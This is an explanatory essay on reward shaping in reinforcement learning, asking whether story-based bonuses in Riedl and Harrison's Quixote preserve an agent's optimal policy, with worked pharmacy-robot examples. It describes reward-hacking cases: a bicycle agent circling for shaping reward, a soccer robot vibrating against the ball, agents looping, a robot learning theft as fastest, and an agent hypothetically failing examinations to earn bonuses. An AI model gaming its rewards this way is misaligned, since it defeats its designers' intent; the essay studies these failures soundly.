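# Whether reward bonuses learned from stories preserve an agent's optimal policy

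## Rewards, policies and stories: the background

In February 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented Quixote, a method for training software agents with human stories. It builds on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, collects numerical rewards and, over many attempts, learns the behavior that earns the most reward. Quixote gives the agent extra reward when its actions match the events of stories about the same situation.

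A robot sent to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible shows why Riedl and Harrison wanted this. It could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. According to Georgia Tech's press statement *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a robot without further guidance would learn to rob the pharmacy, because that is the fastest and cheapest way to finish. Quixote rewards the robot for waiting and for buying the medicine.

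This purpose seems to conflict with the usual standard for added rewards. Engineers often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and they normally want the best course of action to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards guarantee this. That guarantee looks like a defect here, because the pharmacy robot, given such a reward, will still steal and will at most learn to do so sooner.

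### Markov decision processes and optimal policies

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, write as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of possible world states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and R gives the reward. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, for instance from leaving the house to coming back with the medicine.

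A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. Its worth is the expected value of the discounted sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first action, R₁ for the second, and so on. The value is an expectation because actions can have random results. An optimal policy is one that makes this value as high as possible; Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same definition with an undiscounted sum.

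An invented example, which comes from no paper, puts numbers on the pharmacy. Let the task reward, meaning the reward for getting the job done before anything from stories comes in, be 10 for arriving home with the medicine and 0 for everything else. Let γ be 0.9. Stealing takes three actions: walk to the pharmacy, take the medicine, walk home. Buying takes five, since the robot must first walk to the bank and withdraw money. The two routes earn

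- stealing: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1
- buying: 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561

and stealing is optimal. The reward function contains nothing about theft, for or against. Two steps of delay settle the matter.

With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return, so both routes earn 10 and both are optimal. Because a task can have several optimal policies, policy invariance means that an added reward leaves the whole set of them unchanged. A designer can also encourage speed without discounting. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tasks with the same reward at every step, where a negative value pushes the agent to finish in as few steps as it can. At −1 per step and γ = 1, stealing earns −3 and buying earns −5, so stealing is again the better route.

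### What reward shaping is for

A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. An untrained robot wanders, and until it happens to bring the medicine home, it gets no signal about which actions help. Shaping provides earlier signals by adding a reward F to the original reward R, so the agent learns from R′ = R + F. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that this sum defines a new Markov decision process, and that a policy that is optimal there may be suboptimal in the original one.

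A story bonus is an added reward of this sort, given for an action or event that matches one in the stories. In the invented example, suppose the robot gets a bonus of b once per episode for buying the medicine. Buying is the fourth action on its route, so the bonus adds 0.9³ × b = 0.729b. With b = 1, the honest route earns 7.29 and stealing stays optimal. Buying becomes optimal once b exceeds about 2.11. With b = 3, for example, the honest route earns 8.748.

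So the bonus encourages an action without requiring it, and it can be too small to change what the agent does. Riedl describes Quixote similarly in remarks that appear in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, saying that it "simply prefers to not steal" and has not learned a rule against stealing.

Story bonuses are not unusual in this respect. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that guarantees of policy invariance require a particular mathematical form, whereas practical shaping often uses bonuses for events, such as the built-in rewards of the cooking game Overcooked. A plain event bonus lacks the guarantee, but whether it changes the optimal policy depends on the task and the numbers involved. The bonus of 1, for example, does not change it.

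### How stories become data

Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, argues that stories carry social and cultural values which people rarely state outright, and that nobody could write a complete list of them by hand. But published stories make awkward training data because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. A news report about a bank robbery covers what set it apart from other robberies, so a program that learned from the news would miss what most robberies have in common. The same must be true of stories about a trip to the pharmacy, which would rarely mention that people queue and pay, although a robot would need to learn this.

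The way around this is to pay people to write dull stories. Boyang Li, Riedl and two colleagues published the method in 2013 as *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*. Their system, Scheherazade, originally learned how a situation usually unfolds in order to generate new stories about it, not to reward an agent. In a large evaluation, its stories were comparable in quality to simple stories written by untrained people.

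Li (2015) describes the procedure in *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, receive a one-line description of a situation and write 10 to 20 sentences about it, for $0.60 to $1 a story. Each sentence must describe one activity with one verb in the past tense. Characters have fixed names, so the program doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Sixty to eighty stories, which cost roughly $36 to $80 in total, are enough for a situation with 40 to 50 events.

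The program then groups sentences that mean much the same thing. It compares their grammatical structure, the meanings of their words and how far into the story they occur; position helps to separate waiting in line for tickets from waiting in line for popcorn. Each cluster becomes an event, and sentences that fit no cluster drop out as noise. Li's pharmacy collection had 69 stories with an average of 12.6 sentences. Li sorted them by hand into 58 events for comparison and counted 17 percent of the sentences as noise. The automatic clusters reached a purity of 0.705, which means that about seven sentences in ten sat in a cluster where their own event was the most common one. For story generation such errors produce an odd sentence here and there. For an agent that earns money by the event they could be worse, since a muddled cluster can attach a bonus to the wrong act. (Harrison and Riedl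 avoided the problem in their own pharmacy experiment by drawing up the events and their relations by hand.)

The program next infers the relations between events. For every pair, it counts how often one event precedes the other in the stories that contain both, and calculates how surprising that count would be if both orders were equally likely. Suppose two events occur together in eight stories. If one comes first in six of them, Li's formula gives a confidence of about 0.85, which is above the threshold of roughly 0.7 that Li recommends for one version of the method. If it comes first in only five, the confidence is about 0.63, which is below the threshold, so the program at first treats the two events as free to occur in either order. A later pass restores some rejected relations where they make the graph better fit the spacing of events in the stories.

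Mutual exclusion depends on whether events occur, not on their order. Li uses mutual information, which measures how well the occurrence of one event predicts whether another occurs. If mutual information is high and one event tends to occur when the other doesn't, the program marks the two as mutually exclusive. It also marks some events as optional, such as the customer taking change in Li's sample pharmacy graph.

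The result is a plot graph, which consists of events, relations that fix the order of some events, and relations that prevent some events from occurring in the same story. It allows far more stories than the ones it was built from. In *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012) built a bank-robbery graph of 31 events from 60 stories, after correcting the clusters by hand, and found at least 149,148 different sequences in it, nearly all of which no worker had written. An agent whose rewards come from a plot graph therefore earns its bonus for recombinations of human stories as well as the stories themselves, and any missing relation widens the range of behavior that is rewarded.

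### From plot graph to trajectory tree

Before the agent can use a plot graph, Quixote unfolds it into a trajectory tree, in which each path from root to leaf is one story that the graph allows. Another invented example has four possible events: the customer shows a prescription, pays cash, swipes a card, and leaves with the medicine. The customer can pay by cash or card but not both, and can show the prescription before or after paying. Leaving must come after both the prescription and the payment.

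The graph then allows four stories:

- prescription, cash, leave
- prescription, card, leave
- cash, prescription, leave
- card, prescription, leave

The tree's root has three branches, for prescription, cash and card. The prescription branch splits into cash and card. The cash and card branches each lead to the prescription, and all four paths end with the customer leaving. Not counting the root, the tree has eleven nodes for four events, because an event gets a separate node for each history that leads to it.

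Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, use an extended state that combines the state of the world with the agent's position in the story tree. The agent earns a bonus only for an action that moves it to a next node, and each move changes which actions earn a bonus afterwards. Once the robot in the example has paid cash, it gets no bonus for paying again or for swiping a card, but it still gets one for showing the prescription. Harrison and Riedl warn that an agent rewarded for entering a building could otherwise walk in and out forever.

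The tree lengthens training because the number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but it does not by itself change the task. As long as the task reward and the workings of the world depend only on the state of the world, an agent that remembers its place in a story can earn no more task reward than one that does not, and theft earns as much task reward as before. Any change in the optimal policy therefore comes from the bonus.

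### Preserved relative to which task?

Rewarding an agent for imitating stories may change which policy is optimal. Once the rewards are specified, we can determine mathematically whether it does. Deciding whether the change is the one the designers wanted requires a judgment about what the task was supposed to be.

Even the first question has no answer without a baseline. Suppose the designers of the invented pharmacy task had given the robot a penalty of 5 for taking medicine without paying. The penalty falls on the second action, so it lowers the value of stealing by 4.5, to 3.6. Buying is then optimal before any bonus learned from stories is added.

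| Task reward | Story bonus for buying | Value of stealing | Value of buying | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the medicine at home | none | 8.10 | 6.56 | stealing |
| 10 for the medicine at home | 1 | 8.10 | 7.29 | stealing |
| 10 for the medicine at home | 3 | 8.10 | 8.75 | buying |
| the same, minus 5 for theft | none | 3.60 | 6.56 | buying |
| the same, minus 5 for theft | 3 | 3.60 | 8.75 | buying |

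With the bonus of 3, the robot buys the medicine under both task rewards, but the bonus changes the optimal policy under only one of them.

Designers do not always know which of their rewards define the task and which only help the agent learn it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) finds the boundary unclear wherever nobody has written down the true objective, as with self-driving cars. It also offers a way to think about the difference. Giving up some of one thing people really want to get more of another can be reasonable, but a shaping reward only stands in for progress, so sacrificing real results to collect it is a loss. Paying at the pharmacy seems to be something people really want, since a customer who got the medicine faster by robbing the place would not have done the errand better. On that reading, the story bonus fills in a part of the objective that the task reward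 left out, and the change in the optimal policy is intended.

But the bonus cannot be used to show that the new policy is good, because any policy that collects enough of it will score well. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for evaluation under the task reward when shaping only assists the learner, and allows human judgment or another independent evaluator when the new reward replaces the old. A robot that has stopped stealing needs the independent evaluator because it now earns less of the original task reward.

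## Which added rewards leave the optimal policy alone

The theory of safe added rewards grew out of failures like the one reported in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The agent earned extra reward whenever it got closer to the goal but received no penalty for moving away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it collected the bonus on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

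Slides on the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal after the last one. Every move between positions gives a reward of -1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives -1, so an agent that steps forward and back again returns to where it started with a total reward of 1. It can repeat this without limit, so it always gains by putting off the goal.

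*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes the same fault in robot soccer. A robot that earns a reward for getting the ball may vibrate against it, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score.

### Profit from going in circles

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) analyzes the general form of the bicycle's bonus. Let Φ(s) be a number that rises as the agent gets nearer to the goal. The agent's bonus for a move is the rise in Φ, or zero if Φ falls. When the agent returns to its starting point, the total rise in Φ equals the total fall. Since the agent receives a bonus for each rise and no penalty for any fall, it gains reward on every loop along which Φ changes.

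Discounting limits the gain from repeating a loop but doesn't eliminate it. In the grid mazes that Khabibullaev and Dandekar use, going back and forth between two neighboring squares takes six actions, including turns, and adds up to 0.118 in reward per round. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever yields 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

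They trained 20 agents with this bonus, ten in a maze with one gap in a wall and ten in a maze with one gap in a line of lava. None learned the task, and in the final tests almost every episode contained a loop. Other agents had the same measure of distance but also lost reward for moving away, in the form that Ng and colleagues recommend. Their average success rate at the end was 97 percent with the wall and 61 percent with the lava. (Agents without any shaping did slightly better, at 100 and 76 percent, so this particular measure of distance was no help. But it did not ruin the task.)

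A designer can prevent loops by giving each bonus only once, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change the optimal policy. In the invented pharmacy task, the robot could collect the bonus of 3 for buying the medicine only once per episode, and that bonus still made buying optimal.

### The theorem and why it holds

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent pay for retreat what it earned for progress. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this shaping reward for a move from s to s′:

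F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the row of four positions, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward earns −1 + 3 = 2, as before, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

The first half of the theorem, known as sufficiency, is that a shaping reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment and for every task reward. A Φ that guides the agent badly can slow learning, but it cannot make a policy optimal if it was not optimal for the original task.

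The proof needs only addition. Take an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes, and the same cancellation works for any number of steps N:

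total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀), whichever path the agent takes. Because this holds for every path, it also holds for the average over paths when actions have random results.

Now let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. With shaping, this value becomes

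Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential. If stealing is worth 7 and buying 5 in a state with potential 4, shaping reduces these values to 3 and 1, so stealing is still better by 2. Tied actions stay tied, and a nearly optimal policy stays just as close to optimal.

Ng and colleagues derive this result from the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. They subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange to get the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is Q − Φ.

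The theorem allows a loop to earn a nonzero shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and that with discounting a whole loop can too. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is in a state with potential −1, so it has a total shaping reward of 1 still to come. A six-step loop back to that state earns about 0.059, but it also delays the reward still to come by six steps, which reduces its discounted value from 1 to about 0.941. The total is still 1, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

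Milestones can have potentials too. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, and the state recorded how many flags it had already visited. One of the potentials they tried was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags visited and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Without discounting, each flag raises the potential by t/5. The goal itself, with potential zero, adds the last t/10. An agent that finishes has therefore collected 0.9t in shaping rewards, whether it wandered or went straight there. The rewards mark its progress and may help it learn sooner, much as better initial value estimates would, but they give it no reason to prefer one complete route over another.

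### Tasks that end

The cancellation leaves one term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which does not shrink to zero in a task that ends after N steps. Its value depends on the final state, which the agent can choose.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the damage with a choice between two end states. Action a₁ leads to g₁ and earns a task reward of 0. Action a₂ leads to g₂ and earns 100. The starting state has potential 0, g₁ has potential 1000 and g₂ has potential 10. With shaping, a₁ earns 1000γ and a₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so the worse action wins whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.101. For γ = 0.9 the figures are:

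| Reward for the action | a₁, to g₁ | a₂, to g₂ | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 100 | a₂ |
| Shaped, end potentials 1000 and 10 | 900 | 109 | a₁ |
| Shaped, both end potentials 0 | 0 | 100 | a₂ |

Setting the potential of every end state to zero removes the leftover term, so the total shaping reward is again −Φ(s₀). The last step cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from earlier changes in the potential.

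Setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero, as Grześ had proposed in an earlier thesis, is a similar condition but does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. For example, put one extra stop before each end state and move the potentials of 1000 and 10 to these stops. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns 900 for going to the first stop and keeps it, because the final step has no shaping reward. The other route earns only 99, which is 9 for its stop plus 90 in discounted task reward. If the potential at the end is zero instead, the final step to g₁ has a shaping reward of −1000, which discounts to −900 and cancels the 900 earned at the first stop.

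Nor is it sufficient to rule out shaping rewards after the agent has reached the goal, which is how Grześ reads the condition in the 1999 paper. That leaves the potential of the goal free to be anything, and the step into the goal uses it. (Ng and colleagues do set it to zero in a corollary about undiscounted tasks.)

Endless tasks need no such condition because the agent never stops receiving shaping rewards. The same is true when a task that ends is treated as an endless one in which the agent stays in the final state forever. At g₁, with γ = 0.9, each further step would then add a reward of 0.9 × 1000 − 1000 = −100. Discounted to the start, these losses total 900, which exactly cancels the advantage that shaping had given a₁. If a training program stops the episode at g₁, the agent never receives these negative rewards, so the advantage remains.

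Time limits raise the same problem, because any state can turn out to be the last. Grześ's rule is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if that state otherwise has a different potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential when an episode reached their limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential, so the error is small, but it would not be with a shorter limit.

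Whether a story bonus leaves the optimal policy alone depends on the terminal condition, as another calculation for the invented pharmacy task shows. This calculation does not come from a paper. Suppose the robot has a potential of 3 once it has paid for the medicine and 0 before that. Paying is the fourth action on the honest route and adds a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, or 1.97 when discounted to the start. If the potential at home is zero, the walk home subtracts 3, which is also 1.97 when discounted. The two amounts cancel, so buying is worth 6.56, as it was without the bonus, and the robot steals. If the designer instead lets an honest robot keep its potential of 3 at home, the walk home subtracts only 0.3.

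| Story reward for paying | Value of stealing | Value of buying | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.10 | 6.56 | stealing |
| Potential of 3, back to 0 at home | 8.10 | 6.56 | stealing |
| Potential of 3, kept at home | 8.10 | 8.33 | buying |
| Plain bonus of 3 | 8.10 | 8.75 | buying |

A designer who wants to use added reward to make a robot buy instead of steal therefore cannot take all of that reward back at the end. The robot must end up with more reward for buying than for stealing.

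The condition can make an agent behave worse early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use negative potentials that rise to zero at the goal. Lava also ends the episode, so it has potential zero too, and an agent halfway to the goal earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into it. The best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Dying is never optimal, since an agent that reaches the goal collects the same total shaping reward plus the task reward, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps of training, with the larger of two fields of view, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava when the potential followed the straight-line distance to the goal, against 23 percent without shaping. If a robot learned among real people, a guarantee about its final policy would do little to make up for worse behaviour during training.

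### What the theorem rules out

The second half of the theorem, necessity, concerns shaping rewards that do not come from any potential function. *Robusta* (2021) states that for any such reward, there exist a transition function and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. Each such bonus therefore does harm in some environment with some task reward, but not necessarily in the task the designer has in mind.

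A bonus that depends on the action gives the clearest example of how the opponent can succeed. Suppose the bonus is 3 higher for action a than for action b in some state. The opponent picks an environment in which both actions lead to the same next state, and a task reward that is 1 higher for b. Adding the bonus then changes the only optimal action in that state from b to a.

The pharmacy bonus of 1 is a less artificial case. When the medicine is worth 10, the bonus does not change the optimal policy. If the medicine is worth only 4 and everything else stays the same, stealing earns 3.24. Buying earns 2.62 from the task and 0.73 from the bonus, 3.35 in total, and becomes optimal. The bonus changes the robot's route whenever the medicine is worth less than about 4.74.

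Ng and colleagues allow that a bonus of another form can be harmless in a particular task. They write that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). A designer who uses a bonus that isn't potential-based loses only the guarantee that the optimal policy will be preserved whatever the task.

The theorem's restriction also applies to bonuses that depend on what happened earlier. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats everything the agent has experienced as part of its state and shows that only potential-based added rewards always leave the best way of learning unchanged, where the potential is a function of the whole history. This is relevant to stories because what counts as the next event depends on the events before it.

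### When the designer knows part of the environment

Ng and colleagues' proof of necessity assumes that any action might take the agent from any state to any other. In a grid maze, the agent could jump across the map, and in the pharmacy task, it could leave the house and arrive at once with paid-for medicine. Designers usually know that such things cannot happen, and they might hope that this knowledge lets them use more kinds of bonus without changing the optimal policy.

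*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that, in most cases, knowing that some transitions are impossible does not make more bonuses safe. The paper represents this knowledge as a graph of allowed transitions. Transitions missing from the graph are impossible, while those in it may or may not occur. For example, a designer can know that a robot moves only between neighboring squares without knowing where the walls are. A bonus is safe if it preserves the optimal policies for every task reward in every environment that fits the graph.

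Their result requires the graph to have what they term distinguishing actions. Whenever the agent might get from a state s to either of two next states, there must be two different actions that could lead to them, one to each. In other words, the graph must leave open the possibility that the agent controls which of the two it reaches. If this holds, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only safe kind of added reward. (Jenner and colleagues prove this for endless tasks with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, and they treat an end state as one that the agent never leaves.)

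The condition makes sense because a bonus can only distort choices that the agent can make. If the agent could never influence which of two events happened next, a bonus that favored one over the other might be harmless. But the agent does control the choices that stories are supposed to teach, such as whether to pay or steal.

The title of their paper refers to an analogy with physics. A hiker gains the same net height on every path from a valley to a summit, and none on a round trip. Potential-based shaping works like height, with a correction for discounting. Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative, as physicists do with forces, if its total is the same along any two endless paths from the same state. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly those that come from a bounded potential. A designer can therefore test a bonus without searching for Φ. If the total bonus differs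 between two endless paths from the same state, no bounded potential can produce it. A bonus fails this test if the robot keeps it for only one of the two trips to the pharmacy, the honest or the dishonest one.

### When the designer knows the whole task

Jenner and colleagues still require an added reward to preserve the optimal policy for every possible task reward. In an actual project, the environment and the task reward are both given, so many more added rewards preserve the optimal policy.

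Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determine this set completely. Let R₁ be the original reward and R₂ the new one, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor. The two have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state and satisfies, for every state s and action a,

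E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for those actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. E is the average over the possible next states s′. Ψ(s) is the highest value that the agent can achieve from s under the new reward, and the left side is what it can achieve if it begins with a. The condition therefore amounts to this: every action that was optimal must still reach the maximum, and every other action must still fall short.

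An added reward can change how far the other actions fall short of the best one without changing the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping does not do this, because it keeps the gaps between actions exactly as they were. A designer who knows the task can add a large bonus to an inferior action, as long as that action remains inferior. Multiplying the entire reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although it changes all of the gaps.

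In the pharmacy example, with the medicine worth 10 and the bonus at 1, even this small bonus changes the set of optimal policies by the strict standard. Stealing is still the better route from the front door, but the condition covers every state, including those that a thief would never visit. One such state has the robot already at the pharmacy with cash in its hand. Paying and stealing are then both two actions away from home, and both are worth 9 under the task reward alone. The bonus raises the value of paying to 10, so stealing is no longer optimal there.

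Skalse and colleagues also treat the case in which only the agent's actual behavior matters. The reward then has to preserve the optimal actions only in the states that an optimal agent visits, as long as changes in other states don't draw it away. A bonus of 1 meets this standard because it is too small to send a robot without money to the bank, so a robot that leaves home without money still goes straight to the pharmacy and steals. The two standards give different results only for a robot that already has the money, because any bonus above zero makes it pay when paying takes no longer than stealing.

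## Pharmacy World: buying medicine instead of stealing it

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl test an agent on the pharmacy errand in Pharmacy World, a simulated town on a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent's goal is to come home with medicine. The pharmacy stocks strong drugs, which require money and a prescription, and weak drugs, which require only money. Harrison and Riedl want the agent to bring home the strong drugs if it can.

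The agent can withdraw money from a bank teller and buy drugs from the pharmacist, or it can steal the money or the drugs. It needs an examination at the clinic or the doctor's office to get a prescription, and each examination fails with probability 0.25. An agent whose examinations both failed could never buy strong drugs, so Harrison and Riedl added weak drugs to give it a legal way to finish. They expect an agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs to steal them, because theft takes the fewest actions.

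### A graph written by hand

The plot graph that Harrison and Riedl drew up by hand has 13 events, from leaving the house to going home. Two of these, buying strong drugs and buying weak drugs, cannot both happen in the same story. Four others record whether the agent got a prescription at each of the two places. The graph allows 213 stories, and the trajectory tree built from them has 827 nodes.

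Other accounts of the research give a different impression. Riedl describes learning from stories as a way to imitate behavior in simple crowdsourced narratives, and calls it a proof of concept. Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil* covers Riedl and Harrison's companion paper from Georgia Tech, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, and mentions pharmacy stories written for the experiment. The Pharmacy World results in *Towards Learning From Stories* are evidence that a good plot graph can steer an agent, but not that a program can extract one from what people write.

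### How the rewards work

Whenever the agent moves to a new event in the tree, it receives a reward of 10 times the event's importance, which is the share of stories that contain the event. The reward is 10 for an event in every story and 5 for an event in half of them. In every other state, the agent receives −1.

Harrison and Riedl reason that storytellers will more often include the events that matter to the outcome. That makes sense for stories people have told, but when stories are generated from a hand-built graph, the share that include an event also depends on how many places it can occupy. Suppose a graph has four events in a fixed order (leave the house, go to the pharmacy, buy the medicine, go home) and an optional fifth, greeting a neighbor. If the greeting can happen at any point between leaving and arriving home, three of the four possible stories contain it, and its reward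 is 7.5. If it can happen only just after the purchase, one of two stories contains it, and its reward is 5, even though the greeting is equally important in both graphs.

Harrison and Riedl report no separate reward for completing the task and no special penalty for theft. The agent is rewarded for buying the drugs and going home only because both are story events. Georgia Tech says that the reward signal punishes some behaviors, and Vice says that the AI is penalized when it does something other than what people do in the stories. In Pharmacy World, that penalty is the −1 that applies to everything outside the story, so stealing the drugs gets the same −1 as taking a step to the left. An agent that steals gets less reward mainly because it misses the bonuses for the events it skips.

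### What the agent learned

The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. At first the agent chose a random action 80 percent of the time, and this share fell slowly over 200,000 episodes. The discount factor was 1, so only the −1 reward for each ordinary step favored finishing sooner.

The learned policy produces three different trips, depending on the examinations:

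| Examinations | What the agent does | Probability | Story events completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first succeeds | clinic, bank, pharmacy, buys strong drugs, home | 0.75 | 8 |
| The first fails, the second succeeds | clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy, buys strong drugs, home | 0.1875 | 10 |
| Both fail | clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy, buys weak drugs, home | 0.0625 | 10 |

(The probabilities follow from the failure rate of 0.25, and the event counts come from matching each trip to the plot graph. Harrison and Riedl give neither.)

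All three trips are stories that the graph allows, which was Harrison and Riedl's test of success. They conclude that the story rewards prevented theft that a simpler reward function might have produced. But they don't report training an agent on a simpler reward, so the theft is only a prediction, though a safe one if stealing is the shortest way to finish. They also describe only one learned policy and don't give its total reward or the lengths of the routes, so readers can't tell how close the agent came to stealing.

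In the middle row of the table, the agent goes to a second doctor after the first failure, when it could have bought weak drugs. The reported rewards favor the strong drugs only through any difference between the weights of the two purchases, although the agent's choice looks like a preference for them. The rewards also include a bonus for going to the doctor's office and another for the result of the examination, and a failed examination is a story event just as a successful one is. The agent therefore earns reward for the second visit even if the examination fails.

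A failed first examination can even raise the agent's total, since it leads to ten events instead of eight. The agent can't exploit this because it can't influence whether an examination fails. If it could, say by leaving out its symptoms, the bonus might give it a reason to make one fail.

### The bonus as a difference of potentials

The analysis below applies the theorem of Ng and colleagues to Harrison and Riedl's rewards. It is not taken from any paper, and Harrison and Riedl do not discuss policy invariance.

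The natural baseline is the part of the reward that has nothing to do with stories, which is −1 for every step until the agent is home with medicine. Under that reward the best policy is the shortest route, and the agent steals. Everything above −1 is then the story bonus. A story event with importance w gives 10w where an ordinary step gives −1, so its bonus is

f = 10w + 1

or 11 for an event that occurs in every story.

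Now take the extended state, which includes the agent's position in the trajectory tree. Let the potential of a position be the sum of all bonuses on the way to it from the root:

Φ = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k

where f₁ to f_k are the bonuses for the k events completed so far. When the agent completes the next event, Φ rises by exactly the bonus for that event. On every other step the position stays the same and Φ does not change. So for each step, whatever the agent does,

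story bonus = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

This is the formula for potential-based shaping with γ = 1. It applies because each position in the tree has only one path leading to it, and so only one sum. If the state recorded only the agent's location and what it was carrying, the agent could reach the same state through different events with different sums, and no single potential would match them all.

Quixote matches potential-based shaping exactly only when there is no discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 30, potential-based shaping would subtract 3 from the agent's reward on every step that left its place in the story unchanged, a penalty Quixote doesn't apply.

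The agent therefore gains nothing from loops. It never moves backwards in the tree, so if it returns to the same extended state, it can't have completed any events in between and has only collected a −1 for each step. So for γ = 1, the safeguard that Harrison and Riedl built against such loops has the form given in the theorem.

The optimal policy still changes, because episodes end at different potentials and Quixote does not subtract the bonuses it has given. An agent that buys the medicine ends at a leaf of the tree, having collected every bonus on its path. An agent that steals it leaves the house, which is a story event, but then takes actions that appear in no story, so it barely advances through the tree.

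By a rough estimate, a buyer collects at least 44 more reward than a thief who goes straight to the pharmacy, before counting the examination and the purchase. Both kinds of medicine cost money, so presumably every story includes leaving the house, going to the bank, withdrawing money, going to the pharmacy and going home. If so, and if the pharmacy counts only after the bank, the buyer collects at least 55 for these five events and the thief collects 11. This thief would do better than the buyer only if buying took more than 44 extra steps.

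The story bonus favors some sets of events over others, but it does not change the ranking of routes that complete the same events, as the honest routes do. Each event has the same weight wherever it occurs in the tree, so an agent that goes to the bank and then the clinic collects as much bonus as one that goes to the clinic first. The penalty per step decides between them, as it would without stories. This suits Harrison and Riedl, who want stories to define a space of acceptable behavior and the agent to find the best route within it.

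### A smaller errand with exact numbers

The lengths of the routes in Pharmacy World are unknown, so a toy example better shows where the optimal policy changes. Like the previous calculation, this example does not come from any paper.

A robot earns 20 for arriving home with medicine and pays 1 for each step, with γ = 1. Stealing takes 6 steps, so it is worth 14. Buying takes 12 steps, so it is worth 8. The buying route includes three story events, always in this order: withdrawing money at the bank, handing over the prescription at the pharmacy, and paying. Each has a bonus of b, so buying is worth 8 + 3b in total. It beats stealing when

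8 + 3b > 14

which means that b must be greater than 2.

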